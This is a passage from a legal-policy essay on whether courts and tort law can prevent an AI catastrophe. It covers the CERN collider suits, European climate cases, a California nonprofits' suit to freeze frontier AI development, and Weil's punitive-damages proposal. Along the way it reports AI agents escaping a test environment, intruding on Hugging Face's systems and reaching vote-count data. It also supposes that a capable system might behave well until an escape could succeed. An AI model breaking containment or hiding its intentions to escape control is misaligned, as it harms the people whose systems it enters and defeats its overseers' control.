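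Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued CERN and the American agencies that had helped to build its collider, asking a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). Wagner argued that the agencies should have prepared an environmental impact statement. That kind of procedural right can help someone who lives next to a planned dam bring a case, but the judges held that Wagner still needed to show a "credible threat of harm", and that a speculative fear was not enough. An order against the agencies would not have stopped the collider, because the United States was only an observer at CERN. The plaintiffs had not properly served CERN itself. The size of the feared harm, which the judges described as "destruction of the earth", made no difference. *Jurisdiction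 to prevent the end of the world* (2008), a blog post on Gillmor's ruling, noted that she had decided only what a federal court could do and had not ruled on state courts.

A German citizen living in Zurich made a different argument, based on the right to life in the German constitution. She said that the government, as one of CERN's twenty member states, had to press CERN to limit the collider's energy to levels that older machines had already used safely. After losing in the administrative courts, she complained to Germany's Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010).

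The court said that the greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project could have apocalyptic consequences, the state of science and technology must practically rule them out. If scientists are debating a comprehensible route to a catastrophe, or experts cannot completely exclude it, the government must take suitable precautions. If the government is taking part in the activity, it must stop. This comes close to recognising a right not to be put at risk of a catastrophe. The court also did not object that the complainant was in no more danger than anyone else on Earth, which was one of the problems with Hunt's case.

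She lost because of what she had to show before these duties applied to her complaint. The Bundesverfassungsgericht required a coherent account of how the experiment could lead to the disaster, and the account had to meet several conditions:

- It had to deal with the evidence against it, at a reasonable level of expertise.
- It could not rely on assumptions that contradicted the established knowledge of the field.
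- Other people had to be able to test the supposed chain of events independently.
- She could not simply demand that the government prove her wrong, or point to a few isolated warnings.

*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported that a court threw out a German woman's case over CERN's collider because she could not explain coherently how the experiments would end the world. Some of her ideas were unpublished, and nobody had worked them out even in outline. The judges added that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from explaining how it would happen, because otherwise anybody could block any research by inventing a sufficiently frightening story. A higher administrative court in Münster later rejected a German woman's attempt to stop the collider, relying on CERN's safety reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating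 Black Hole, Court Says*.

An AI complaint could do better. The German judges distinguished the collider from earlier cases about nuclear power, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity kills and the dispute was whether engineers could contain it. The fear that a chatbot will help someone make a virus is more like the nuclear cases, because nobody doubts that viruses kill and the disagreement is about how much the model helps and how well its safeguards work. The fear that AI agents will escape human control and cause a catastrophe falls between the collider and nuclear cases. Each step is open to dispute, but scientists publish arguments about it, and OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July.

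The complainant would probably still lose at a later stage. Under German law, the state fails in its duty to protect life only if it has done nothing, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable or completely inadequate. Germany could point to the EU's AI Act. Where the science is disputed, courts check whether the government has assessed the risk responsibly rather than making their own assessment.

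### Why did four Swiss women lose while their association won?

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, an association of older women and four of its members complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposes them to worse heatwaves. On 9 April 2024, the court rejected the four women's complaints but ruled in favour of the association by sixteen votes to one.

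The Convention does not let people complain on behalf of the general public. Climate change affects almost everybody, so if ordinary exposure were enough, almost anybody could sue. The judges therefore set an "especially high" threshold for individuals, which the court's factsheet *Climate change* summarises. A person must face severe effects, or a severe risk of them, and must urgently need individual protection because no adequate measures exist to reduce the harm. The judges accepted that heatwaves affected the four women's quality of life, but saw no evidence that the women were, or would be, exposed severely enough to need individual protection. On the same day they rejected a complaint by Damien Carême, a former mayor of a French coastal town at risk of flooding, who had since moved to Brussels.

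An association faces a different test. It must be lawfully established, exist to defend the human rights of its members or other affected people, and be genuinely qualified to represent people whom climate change threatens. It does not have to show that any of its members would pass the test for individuals, so the KlimaSeniorinnen could win on behalf of women whose own complaints the judges would have thrown out. The judges found that Switzerland had failed to protect private and family life, partly because it had not quantified its emissions limits, through a carbon budget or otherwise. The association also won the point that the Mühleberg residents had lost, because the Swiss courts had not seriously considered its case.

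The European Court of Human Rights justified this by pointing out that climate change is a shared problem, that future generations will suffer more from today's decisions but have no say in them, and that politicians tend to put short-term interests first. But it also said that governments owe their legal duties under the Convention to people alive now. The court used the interests of future people as a reason to hear a complaint by living ones, so it did not have to solve Parfit's problem.

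### Does the reasoning carry over to AI?

The judges explained why their older environmental cases did not fit climate change. In those cases the harm came from an identifiable source, such as a factory, and the people exposed to it lived nearby. Greenhouse gases come from countless sources and harm people all over the world. A possible AI catastrophe resembles both, because the source would be one of a few known companies but the victims could be anywhere. An association could argue that it needs the new rule because no individual could show that she was in special danger. A government could answer that the judges designed the rule for climate change, and that cases about a known source of danger, such as *Balmer-Schafroth*, still apply.

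The science is the larger obstacle. The judges relied heavily on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose methods and review process they praised. Based on those reports, they found that climate change was already happening and threatened people's rights, and that limiting warming to 1.5°C would reduce the danger. Governments had also accepted duties to act under climate treaties. The nearest equivalent for AI, the International AI Safety Report, reviews the evidence in a similar way, but it records deep disagreement among experts about whether people could lose control of AI systems. There is also no agreed level of safe AI development comparable to the 1.5°C limit, so a court would find it much harder to say how far a government had fallen short.

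A claim may not require settled science about the whole chain of events. In *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* (2025), the same court let two organisations challenge licences to explore for oil in the Barents Sea. Exploration does not always lead to extraction, which would need further permits, but the judges held that this did not break the link to climate change. By analogy, an association might challenge weak regulation of AI training before a company has released the model. The analogy is imperfect because burning oil certainly adds to warming, whereas most training runs will probably never hurt anyone. The organisations also lost on the merits.

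An association would also have to be careful what it asked for. In *Fliegenschnee v. Austria* (2025), the applicants wanted a minister to ban the sale of fossil fuels, and the judges ruled that the Convention does not entitle anyone to a particular measure of their choice. A demand to stop one company's training run would probably fail for the same reason. The association would have a better chance if its government had not assessed catastrophic risks at all, or had no rules for them.

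Challenging EU rules directly would be harder still. The EU's Court of Justice requires people who challenge a law to show that it affects them differently from everyone else. In the *Carvalho* case of 2021, it turned away ten families who said the EU's climate targets were too weak, so a person who challenged the EU's delay of its AI rules would probably fail too.

Geography limits the Strasbourg route as well. In *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people in Portugal tried to hold 32 other countries responsible for their emissions, but the judges ruled that each government has obligations only to people within its own jurisdiction. Many of the leading AI developers are American, and the United States is not a party to the Convention. A European association could complain about how its own government regulates American models used there, but not about what the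 United States allows those companies to build.

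## Can advocacy groups sue in state court on behalf of the public?

In April 2026 a San Francisco judge issued a restraining order against OpenAI, days after a woman suing as Jane Doe said she was in immediate danger. Her ex-boyfriend had spent months using ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues, according to her lawyers' request for the order, Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). By her account, OpenAI's safety systems flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025. The company banned him and rejected his appeal, then restored the account a day later with an apology. Doe reported him that November. Police arrested him in January, but he left custody on 8 April after the state took too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility.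 Doe sued the next day. OpenAI offered to suspend the account, and the judge ordered the company to keep it blocked.

The flag concerned a possible danger to many people, but only Doe was in a position to sue, because strangers the man might have attacked didn't know the account existed. Doe asked the judge to make OpenAI warn them too.

On 12 November, four nonprofits asked the same court for a much larger order on behalf of people who are in no special danger. They were Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Irreplaceable Education Fund; and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them.

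### What the nonprofits want

The plaintiffs sued seven legal entities belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a court order that would stop these companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most capable current model. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order would also stop them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no defendant had responded in court by 13 November and no judge had ruled.

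This order is less drastic than Hunt's request to remove OpenAI's products from Hawaii, because customers could keep using today's models. But a judge would have to decide what "more capable" means. For example, a company might train a small virology model that is worse than its best model at everything except designing viruses. That model might be the most dangerous thing the company has built, and it is unclear whether the order would cover it. A company can be punished for disobeying an injunction, so it needs to know in advance what the injunction forbids.

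Suing five companies together partly answers Judge Otake's objection that stopping OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to continue. A court order against all five would also avoid an antitrust problem with voluntary slowdowns. The subscribers who brought the antitrust case object only to an agreement between rivals, The Korea Times reported. Companies ordered to stop would not need one. If the five instead settled with the nonprofits by jointly promising to slow down, the subscribers could challenge the settlement.

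### Borrowing other laws

The nonprofits make a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The law protects the public as well as competitors. A plaintiff can treat a violation of another law as unfair competition, even if that other law gives her no right to sue. Courts can issue injunctions against a business that merely proposes to do something unlawful, which suits a case about prevention. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages, but they can sometimes recover money that the business took from them.

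A practice can also be unfair without being illegal, and courts often ask whether it offends a policy that the legislature has declared. The nonprofits rely on three such policies, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Without the Unfair Competition Law, they would have trouble enforcing any of them:

| Policy | Who can normally go to court over it |
|---|---|
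| Developing frontier AI safely | The attorney general, under the state's 2025 law on frontier AI |
| Not creating a public nuisance | Public officials, or a private person whom the nuisance injures in a special way |
| Protecting computers from unauthorised access | Prosecutors, or the owner of a computer who suffers a loss |

Hugging Face could use the computer-access law, but it has said it will not sue for now. The nuisance rule excludes people like Hunt because it requires an injury different in kind from everyone else's. The nonprofits hope that by borrowing these policies they will not have to show they are special victims of AI.

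The companies will probably say that this defeats the purpose of those limits. They can argue that if the legislature gave enforcement of its 2025 frontier AI law to the attorney general, a private group should not enforce the same policy by another route. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that the Unfair Competition Law cannot forbid conduct that the legislature has permitted. The 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which assumes that they will keep building models. The nonprofits can reply that in *Cel-Tech* the court also distinguished between making an activity lawful and merely failing to ban it, and California has never declared that a company may build systems it cannot control.

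### Standing by diverted resources

Before 2004, the nonprofits could have sued without any loss of their own, because the Unfair Competition Law let anyone sue on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers abused this by demanding settlements from thousands of small businesses over trivial violations. California's voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. State attorneys general don't have to show such a loss, and Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that several have also sued OpenAI.

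A plaintiff who meets the test can still ask for an order that mainly helps other people. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court called this a public injunction and held that a plaintiff can seek one without certifying a class. Advocacy groups can therefore sue for the public's benefit in California if they have lost something themselves.

The nonprofits say they lost staff time and money. They had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models threaten, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They are relying on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, an insurer, had allegedly threatened doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding. The California Supreme Court held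 that this could count as lost money or property, on several conditions:

- The organisation must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute.
- The practice must threaten that mission.
- The organisation must spend the money responding to the threat.
- Costs of the lawsuit itself, or of preparing for it, do not count.

At $60 an hour, 250 hours of staff time would cost $15,000. An organisation with this fairly small loss can therefore seek an order that would cost the defendants billions. Under the same law, a person who bears a one in a million risk of death, the danger the order is meant to prevent, cannot sue over that risk alone because they have not yet lost any money.

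Federal courts have become less willing to let a group sue on the ground that it spent money responding to the conduct it opposes. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court let a housing group sue a landlord for lying about vacant flats, because the lies had disrupted the group's counselling service. Lower courts read the case broadly. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical associations relied on it to challenge the FDA's decision on mifepristone, saying that they had spent money studying the drug and campaigning against the decision. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing", because otherwise almost any group could challenge almost any policy by spending a dollar to oppose it.

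California's courts may interpret their own state's law differently, and the state constitution has no equivalent of Article III's "cases" and "controversies". But Proposition 64's statement of purpose referred to injury in fact under the US Constitution's standing requirements. The companies can argue that California voters adopted the federal test, and that the US Supreme Court explained in 2024 what the test had always meant. The nonprofits can answer that *Aetna* interprets a California statute and that voters in 2004 would have had the broader reading of *Havens* in mind. Only the California Supreme Court can overrule *Aetna*, so a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow it for now.

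Moving the case to federal court would probably not help the companies either. Defendants can sometimes do this, but a federal judge who decided that the nonprofits lacked federal standing would have to send it back to state court.

A more promising objection is that the spending counts only if it responded to the practice the nonprofits want stopped. In Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, which reproduces the groups' press release, the head of Heat Initiative mentions chatbots that pushed children towards suicide and tools that turned children's photos into sexual abuse images. Staff time spent on those problems is a response to existing products, which the order would leave on the market. The Alliance for Secure AI's concern fits the order much better, but campaigning about dangerous AI is its ordinary work, so the companies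 will ask what it gave up. The groups will also have to connect some of their spending to each company, since time spent responding to ChatGPT does little to show that Meta caused them any expense.

### The executives' warnings

The judge in *Hunt* objected that Hunt described harms AI "could" or "may" cause. The nonprofits have tried to avoid this objection by quoting the defendants. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that they cite Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei, who in 2025 put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 25%. They also cite Elon Musk, who said in 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation.

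Courts normally exclude second-hand statements as evidence, but they make an exception for what a party to the case has said. The warnings also make it harder for the companies to call the danger absurd. Under Nash's proposal, a judge would have to choose between experts' very different estimates of the risk, but here the head of a defendant company has himself given a high estimate.

The judge can't apply Amodei's 25% directly, though, because he was talking about the whole future of AI, while the order concerns whatever the five companies build next. Suppose the 25% were spread evenly over twenty more generations of models. Each generation would then carry a risk of about 1.4%, and if five companies contributed equally, each company's share would be about 0.3%. That is three times the risk of the imaginary project that might kill eight million people, which would still be alarming but is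 far below 25%. Altman's remark is weaker evidence because he made it in the year he co-founded OpenAI, long before the company built ChatGPT.

Anthropic's admission about insurance may be more useful to the nonprofits. According to Athrappully, the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A court usually grants an injunction only if money would be an inadequate remedy. The filing helps the nonprofits show this, because a company cannot easily promise to pay later for a disaster that it says insurers might be unable to cover. However, companies often list remote risks in such filings to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the filing is poor evidence that the disaster is likely.

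This use of the warnings could make executives more guarded, because talking openly about the dangers gives anyone who wants to sue their company more evidence than playing them down does. Securities law limits how much a public company can withhold about a serious risk, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate the odds in interviews.

### How the companies might answer

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. Even if the nonprofits have standing, the companies have several other arguments.

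The companies can argue that the harm is speculative. A plaintiff in California does not have to wait until a threatened harm happens, as Doe's lawyers pointed out, but a court will want to see that it is probable. Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* reports that the nonprofits also point to an incident in which agents allegedly reached state vote-count data. All these incidents are good evidence that more intrusions will follow, but much weaker evidence of a pandemic, which would involve different abilities and probably a human who wanted to cause one.

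Existing models caused the incidents, so freezing development would not prevent a repeat. The nonprofits respond that developers who cannot control these models should not build stronger ones. A judge might agree that the intrusions are a public nuisance but decide that a narrower order, such as one requiring better containment during tests, would be enough. The nonprofits would get far less than they asked for, but a court would still have acted against a danger to the public before any catastrophe happened.

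A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary order before trial weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This favoured Doe, because blocking one account did OpenAI almost no harm and she said her life was at risk. A freeze would do the five companies a great deal of harm, and if the judge counted only the nonprofits' own losses, a few weeks of staff time would not come close to outweighing it. The nonprofits need the judge to count the danger to the public, and *McGill* gives them some support, since protecting the public is the purpose of a public injunction. When a government sues to stop a violation of a law that provides for injunctions, California courts may presume that the public would be harmed, but the nonprofits do not get this presumption.

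The companies can also deny that they would cause the harm. In the pathogen case, the person who made the virus would be the obvious culprit. Edelson PC cites a California rule that a person's duty of care includes not exposing others to unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct. If an AI agent causes the harm without anyone directing it, California law does not let its developer argue in its defence that the AI acted autonomously. The companies could still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable and whether their model made any real difference.

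A judge might also be reluctant to decide something so important for the whole economy. California courts sometimes refuse injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law that would mean settling complex economic policy, when a legislature or regulator is better placed to handle it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide asked for an order that would make ChatGPT verify its users' ages, among other things. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* remarks that this request "amounts to public policy". A freeze on frontier development would be a much larger policy, and the companies could add that Congress may now take up the subject. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, says the nonprofits are only asking the court to apply existing law. He has a point, since the legislature chose to write a very broad statute and left judges to apply it, but it is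 hard to believe that anyone who voted for it had such a freeze in mind.

The order would reach well beyond California. When San Francisco's city attorney asked the same court to shut down websites that make fake nude images, Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, told KQED that she expected the operators to resist a worldwide shutdown for breaking local laws. The court could more easily restrain the AI companies, since at least four of the five have their headquarters in California, and the Unfair Competition Law covers what a business does there even if some of the effects are elsewhere. An injunction also binds the company itself, so moving a training run to Texas would not avoid it. It would not bind developers that the nonprofits have not sued, including those in China, so it would reduce the risk by less than it first appears. The judge could consider this when deciding whether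 the burden of the order was justified.

The last likely defence is freedom of speech. Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, used it when a mother sued the company over her son's suicide. In a motion quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the First Amendment protects chatbots' output and the public's right to receive it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that early stage. The order the nonprofits want would not single out anything a model might write, and the public could keep using existing models, so it looks more like a restriction on a dangerous activity than like censorship. The companies would reply that writing software is a form of expression, which some courts have accepted, and that a ban on unbuilt models suppresses everything those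 models would have produced.

If the nonprofits won, the companies could ask the US Supreme Court to review this defence, since it decides what the First Amendment protects, though it does not review state courts' interpretation of state law. The nonprofits' lack of federal standing would not necessarily prevent review, because an injunction would injure the companies themselves.

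## Does the threat of damages after a disaster prevent it?

The nonprofits in San Francisco want a court to act before any harm occurs. Courts award damages afterwards, but the threat of damages can still protect people who never sue.

Suppose a company thinks its product has a 5% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost $100 million in damages. Its expected damages are $5 million a year. If a safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance to 1%, expected damages fall to $1 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. The company has reason to buy it before anyone is hurt, and without a regulator's order, as long as it believes that victims would sue and that it would have to pay them.

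The strength of this threat depends on what victims must prove. Under a negligence rule, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and no court has settled what that means for a frontier AI developer. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

### When does liability work better than regulation?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety rules that apply before an accident. He argued that the choice between them should depend on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

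One argument for liability over regulation is that a company usually understands its product better than an official does. If the company has to pay for accidents, it can choose the cheapest way to prevent them, whereas a regulator might order the wrong precaution. Frontier developers know far more than outsiders about how they trained and tested their models, but their advantage is smaller for catastrophes, because there has not yet been one caused by AI. A government's biologists may know more than a developer about whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a virus, and a regulator that inspects several developers can compare them.

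Liability also seems cheaper to run than regulation, because courts and lawyers cost money only after an accident, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. But only a few companies train frontier models, so inspecting them would be cheap compared with the damage a disaster could do.

The other two conditions favour regulation. A frontier developer might well escape a lawsuit after an engineered pandemic, because investigators might never learn that the culprit had used a chatbot. If he ran an open model on his own computer, there might be no record of the conversation. Even Hugging Face's investigators could not tell whose agents had attacked the company. And no developer could pay the damages for the worst disasters.

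In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability is a weaker deterrent because those who cause harm might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. He thought it generally best to use both.

### The loss a company cannot pay

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $20 trillion of harm. That is roughly equivalent to two million deaths at $10 million a life, the value used earlier. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion a year.

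| | Everyone | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $20 trillion | At most $1 trillion |
| Expected loss each year | $20 billion | At most $1 billion |
| Yearly saving from a safeguard that halves the chance | $10 billion | At most $500 million |

If the safeguard costs $3 billion a year, it is worth the money for the world but not for the company, which can't pay more in damages than its total value. This is the judgment-proof problem, and even a company worth $1 trillion has it if the disaster is large enough. The company also has no financial reason to make a catastrophe less severe unless it can bring the damage below $1 trillion. A stockpile of vaccines that cut the harm from $20 trillion to $5 trillion would save its shareholders nothing.

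The company's real exposure is probably smaller still, because most of its market value would vanish after a catastrophe, before any court could distribute it. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). With the invented odds, that valuation gives an expected loss of $1.5 billion a year, but it reflects profits that investors hope for. The cash that Anthropic raised, about $79 billion before fees, is a better guide to what victims could collect. If they could collect only that, the expected loss would be $79 million a year.

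Companies have other reasons to be careful. Their executives and shareholders would face the catastrophe too, and some might die in it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law, which governs this duty, only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce it, so the strangers at risk cannot.

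### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has the most developed plan for making the threat of damages deter AI disasters. His article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the judgment-proof problem. He thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate, so the ordinary threat of damages doesn't address most of the risk. In a summary of the article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he blames current American law for requiring claimants to prove negligence and for tightly limiting punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim.

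His remedy has three parts, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's notice for a talk he gave there.

Under strict liability, American law already makes people pay for harm from "abnormally dangerous" activities even if they took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of someone hit by flying rubble when a neighbour blasts with dynamite. He argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category because it is uncommon and can endanger others even when the developer is careful.

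**Compulsory insurance.** Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and more of it as their models gained more dangerous abilities.

Insurance can cover an accident that costs $1 billion but probably not one that costs $20 trillion. Weil would have courts award punitive damages for the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it, while the company can still pay. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and under his proposal they would have to award them against companies that were neither.

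In a comment on his summary, Weil explained that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a painkiller, preventing that error may do nothing to reduce the risk of a pandemic, and the patient would then get only ordinary compensation. If it helps someone poison a town's water, better safeguards against dangerous requests might have prevented that and also made an engineered virus less likely, so punitive damages could be available.

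### What would an award look like?

The company in the table creates expected harm of $20 billion a year but already faces at most $1 billion of it, leaving $19 billion a year that it does not face. Suppose a smaller accident, such as the poisoning, has a 10% chance of happening each year, and the same precautions would reduce its risk and the risk of a catastrophe in the same proportion. Punitive damages after a poisoning would then have to be $190 billion for their expected value to equal the missing $19 billion. If the precautions would have been only half as effective against the catastrophe as against the poisoning, the award would fall to $95 billion.

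A company facing this rule would have the right incentive years before any poisoning. The safeguard that halves both risks costs $3 billion a year and would now save the company about $10 billion a year.

The rule also gives someone a way to sue over the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody can sue over a pandemic that hasn't happened, but a resident who has been poisoned can sue over her own injury and hospital bill, and the size of her award would reflect the danger to everybody else. Hugging Face was in a similar position. It chose not to sue OpenAI, and compensation for some rebuilt machines gave it little reason to. If a court could have added billions of dollars for the risk that the intrusion revealed, the company would have found it much harder to drop the matter.

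If twenty people shared the $190 billion, each would get a seemingly absurd windfall of $9.5 billion. But Weil's aim is to change what companies do before a disaster, and for that it doesn't matter who receives the money. Several American states already take a share of punitive awards, and a legislature could send nearly all of this one to a public fund, as long as the victims kept enough to make suing worthwhile.

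### What if there is no smaller accident?

The method depends on smaller accidents happening first, and often enough. If the chance of a poisoning were 1% a year instead of 10%, the award would have to be $1.9 trillion, which the company couldn't pay either. With these figures, the judgment-proof problem returns if smaller accidents happen less than about once every fifty years. Even then the rule would help, since a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, ten times what the company faces without the rule.

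Some catastrophes may give no warning that a court could act on. A capable system trying to escape its developers' control might behave well until it was likely to succeed. Many near-misses also happen inside the company. If agents take over some of OpenAI's own systems during a test, only OpenAI suffers a loss, so no one can claim punitive damages for the risk this reveals.

Weil conceded in the same comment that liability might also push companies to eliminate the smaller accidents, or "warning shots", without doing much about catastrophic risk. A developer could train its model to refuse questions about water supplies and leave its answers about viruses unchanged. Weil's restriction on when punitive damages apply is partly meant to address this, since it ties the award to precautions that reduce both dangers. The restriction keeps companies from paying punitive damages for accidents unrelated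 to catastrophic risk, but it's less clear that it stops them from preventing only the small accidents that would trigger those damages.

Companies might also hide accidents. OpenAI reported its own role in the Hugging Face intrusion, but under a rule that made such an admission cost billions of dollars, the next company would be more reluctant to make one. Weil's plan would work much better alongside a legal duty to report incidents.

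### Could a court calculate it?

The award also depends on estimating how likely a catastrophe is. With the same $20 trillion of harm and the same company, the results vary enormously:

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Yearly chance of the smaller accident | Punitive award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | $190 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | $190 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | $1.9 trillion |
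| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $1.9 trillion |

Honest experts' estimates could differ by more than those in this table. The award could range from one that a large company would hardly notice, if the jury believed the defendant's expert, to one that would bankrupt it, if the jury believed the plaintiff's. Nash's proposal for standing had the same weakness, but it is somewhat less serious here because an accident has already happened, the lawyers would have the company's test results and internal messages, and the estimate doesn't decide whether the victim may sue.

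But if a jury can estimate the risk, so can a government, which could charge the company $19 billion a year without waiting for a poisoning. Shavell compares liability with such corrective taxes in a survey of accident law. A tax would apply even to catastrophes that give no warning, and it would need no claimant. The case for Weil's version has to be either that evidence from a real accident makes the estimate much better or that judges will act when legislators won't. The second argument seems stronger to me.

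### The constitutional limit

If the poisoning victims' own losses come to $100 million, an award of $190 billion would be 1,900 times that. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely satisfy constitutional due process. At nine times, punitive damages would be $900 million. A 10% chance of paying that is an expected cost to the company of $90 million a year, less than half of one per cent of the missing $19 billion.

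The Court has sometimes considered potential harm when reviewing punitive damages. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld punitive damages of $10 million where the actual loss was only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. Weil's argument seems similar, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and it explained that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Almost everyone a pandemic would kill is outside the poisoned residents' lawsuit, so Weil's award is close to what the Court forbade in *Williams*.

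Under current law, a trial court could not impose the award that Weil's method requires. Congress might be able to change that by fixing damages in advance for particular kinds of AI accident, according to the danger they reveal. Courts are usually more lenient about sums set by a legislature, like the copyright damages that pushed Anthropic to settle with authors. Judges would still review the amounts, and nobody knows whether they would accept figures in the billions.

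Weil says his prescriptions are much more controversial than his account of existing law, and that most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or doubt that his plan is politically feasible. The doubt about feasibility is fair, because a legislature willing to pass his plan would probably also be willing to regulate developers directly.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that frontier developers create risks for other people. He is right in principle, and liability also lets the company choose its precautions, whereas a regulator has to know which ones to order. But Shavell's conditions count against making liability the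 centrepiece for catastrophes. Weil's punitive damages deal with a company's inability to pay only if smaller, related accidents happen first, and they don't help when nobody can identify the company responsible.

### Will anyone insure it?

Compulsory insurance would provide money for victims and give insurers a reason to check what developers are doing. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, explains the insurers' incentive by comparing it to fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but the owner has little reason to pay for their protection. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread, so it may be willing to pay. An insurer that covered several frontier developers might similarly pay for safety research that all of them could use.

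Insurance money matters less for the largest companies, since a $50 billion policy would add only 5% to what victims could collect from one worth $1 trillion. The same policy would matter far more for a start-up with few assets and a dangerous virology model.

Insurers have lately been moving away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions they file, and AIG said it had no plans to implement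 those it had requested, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*.

Some insurers now sell AI policies, but the terms fit frontier models badly. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, which would probably rule out an agent that breaks into another company during a test. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could describe every frontier model.

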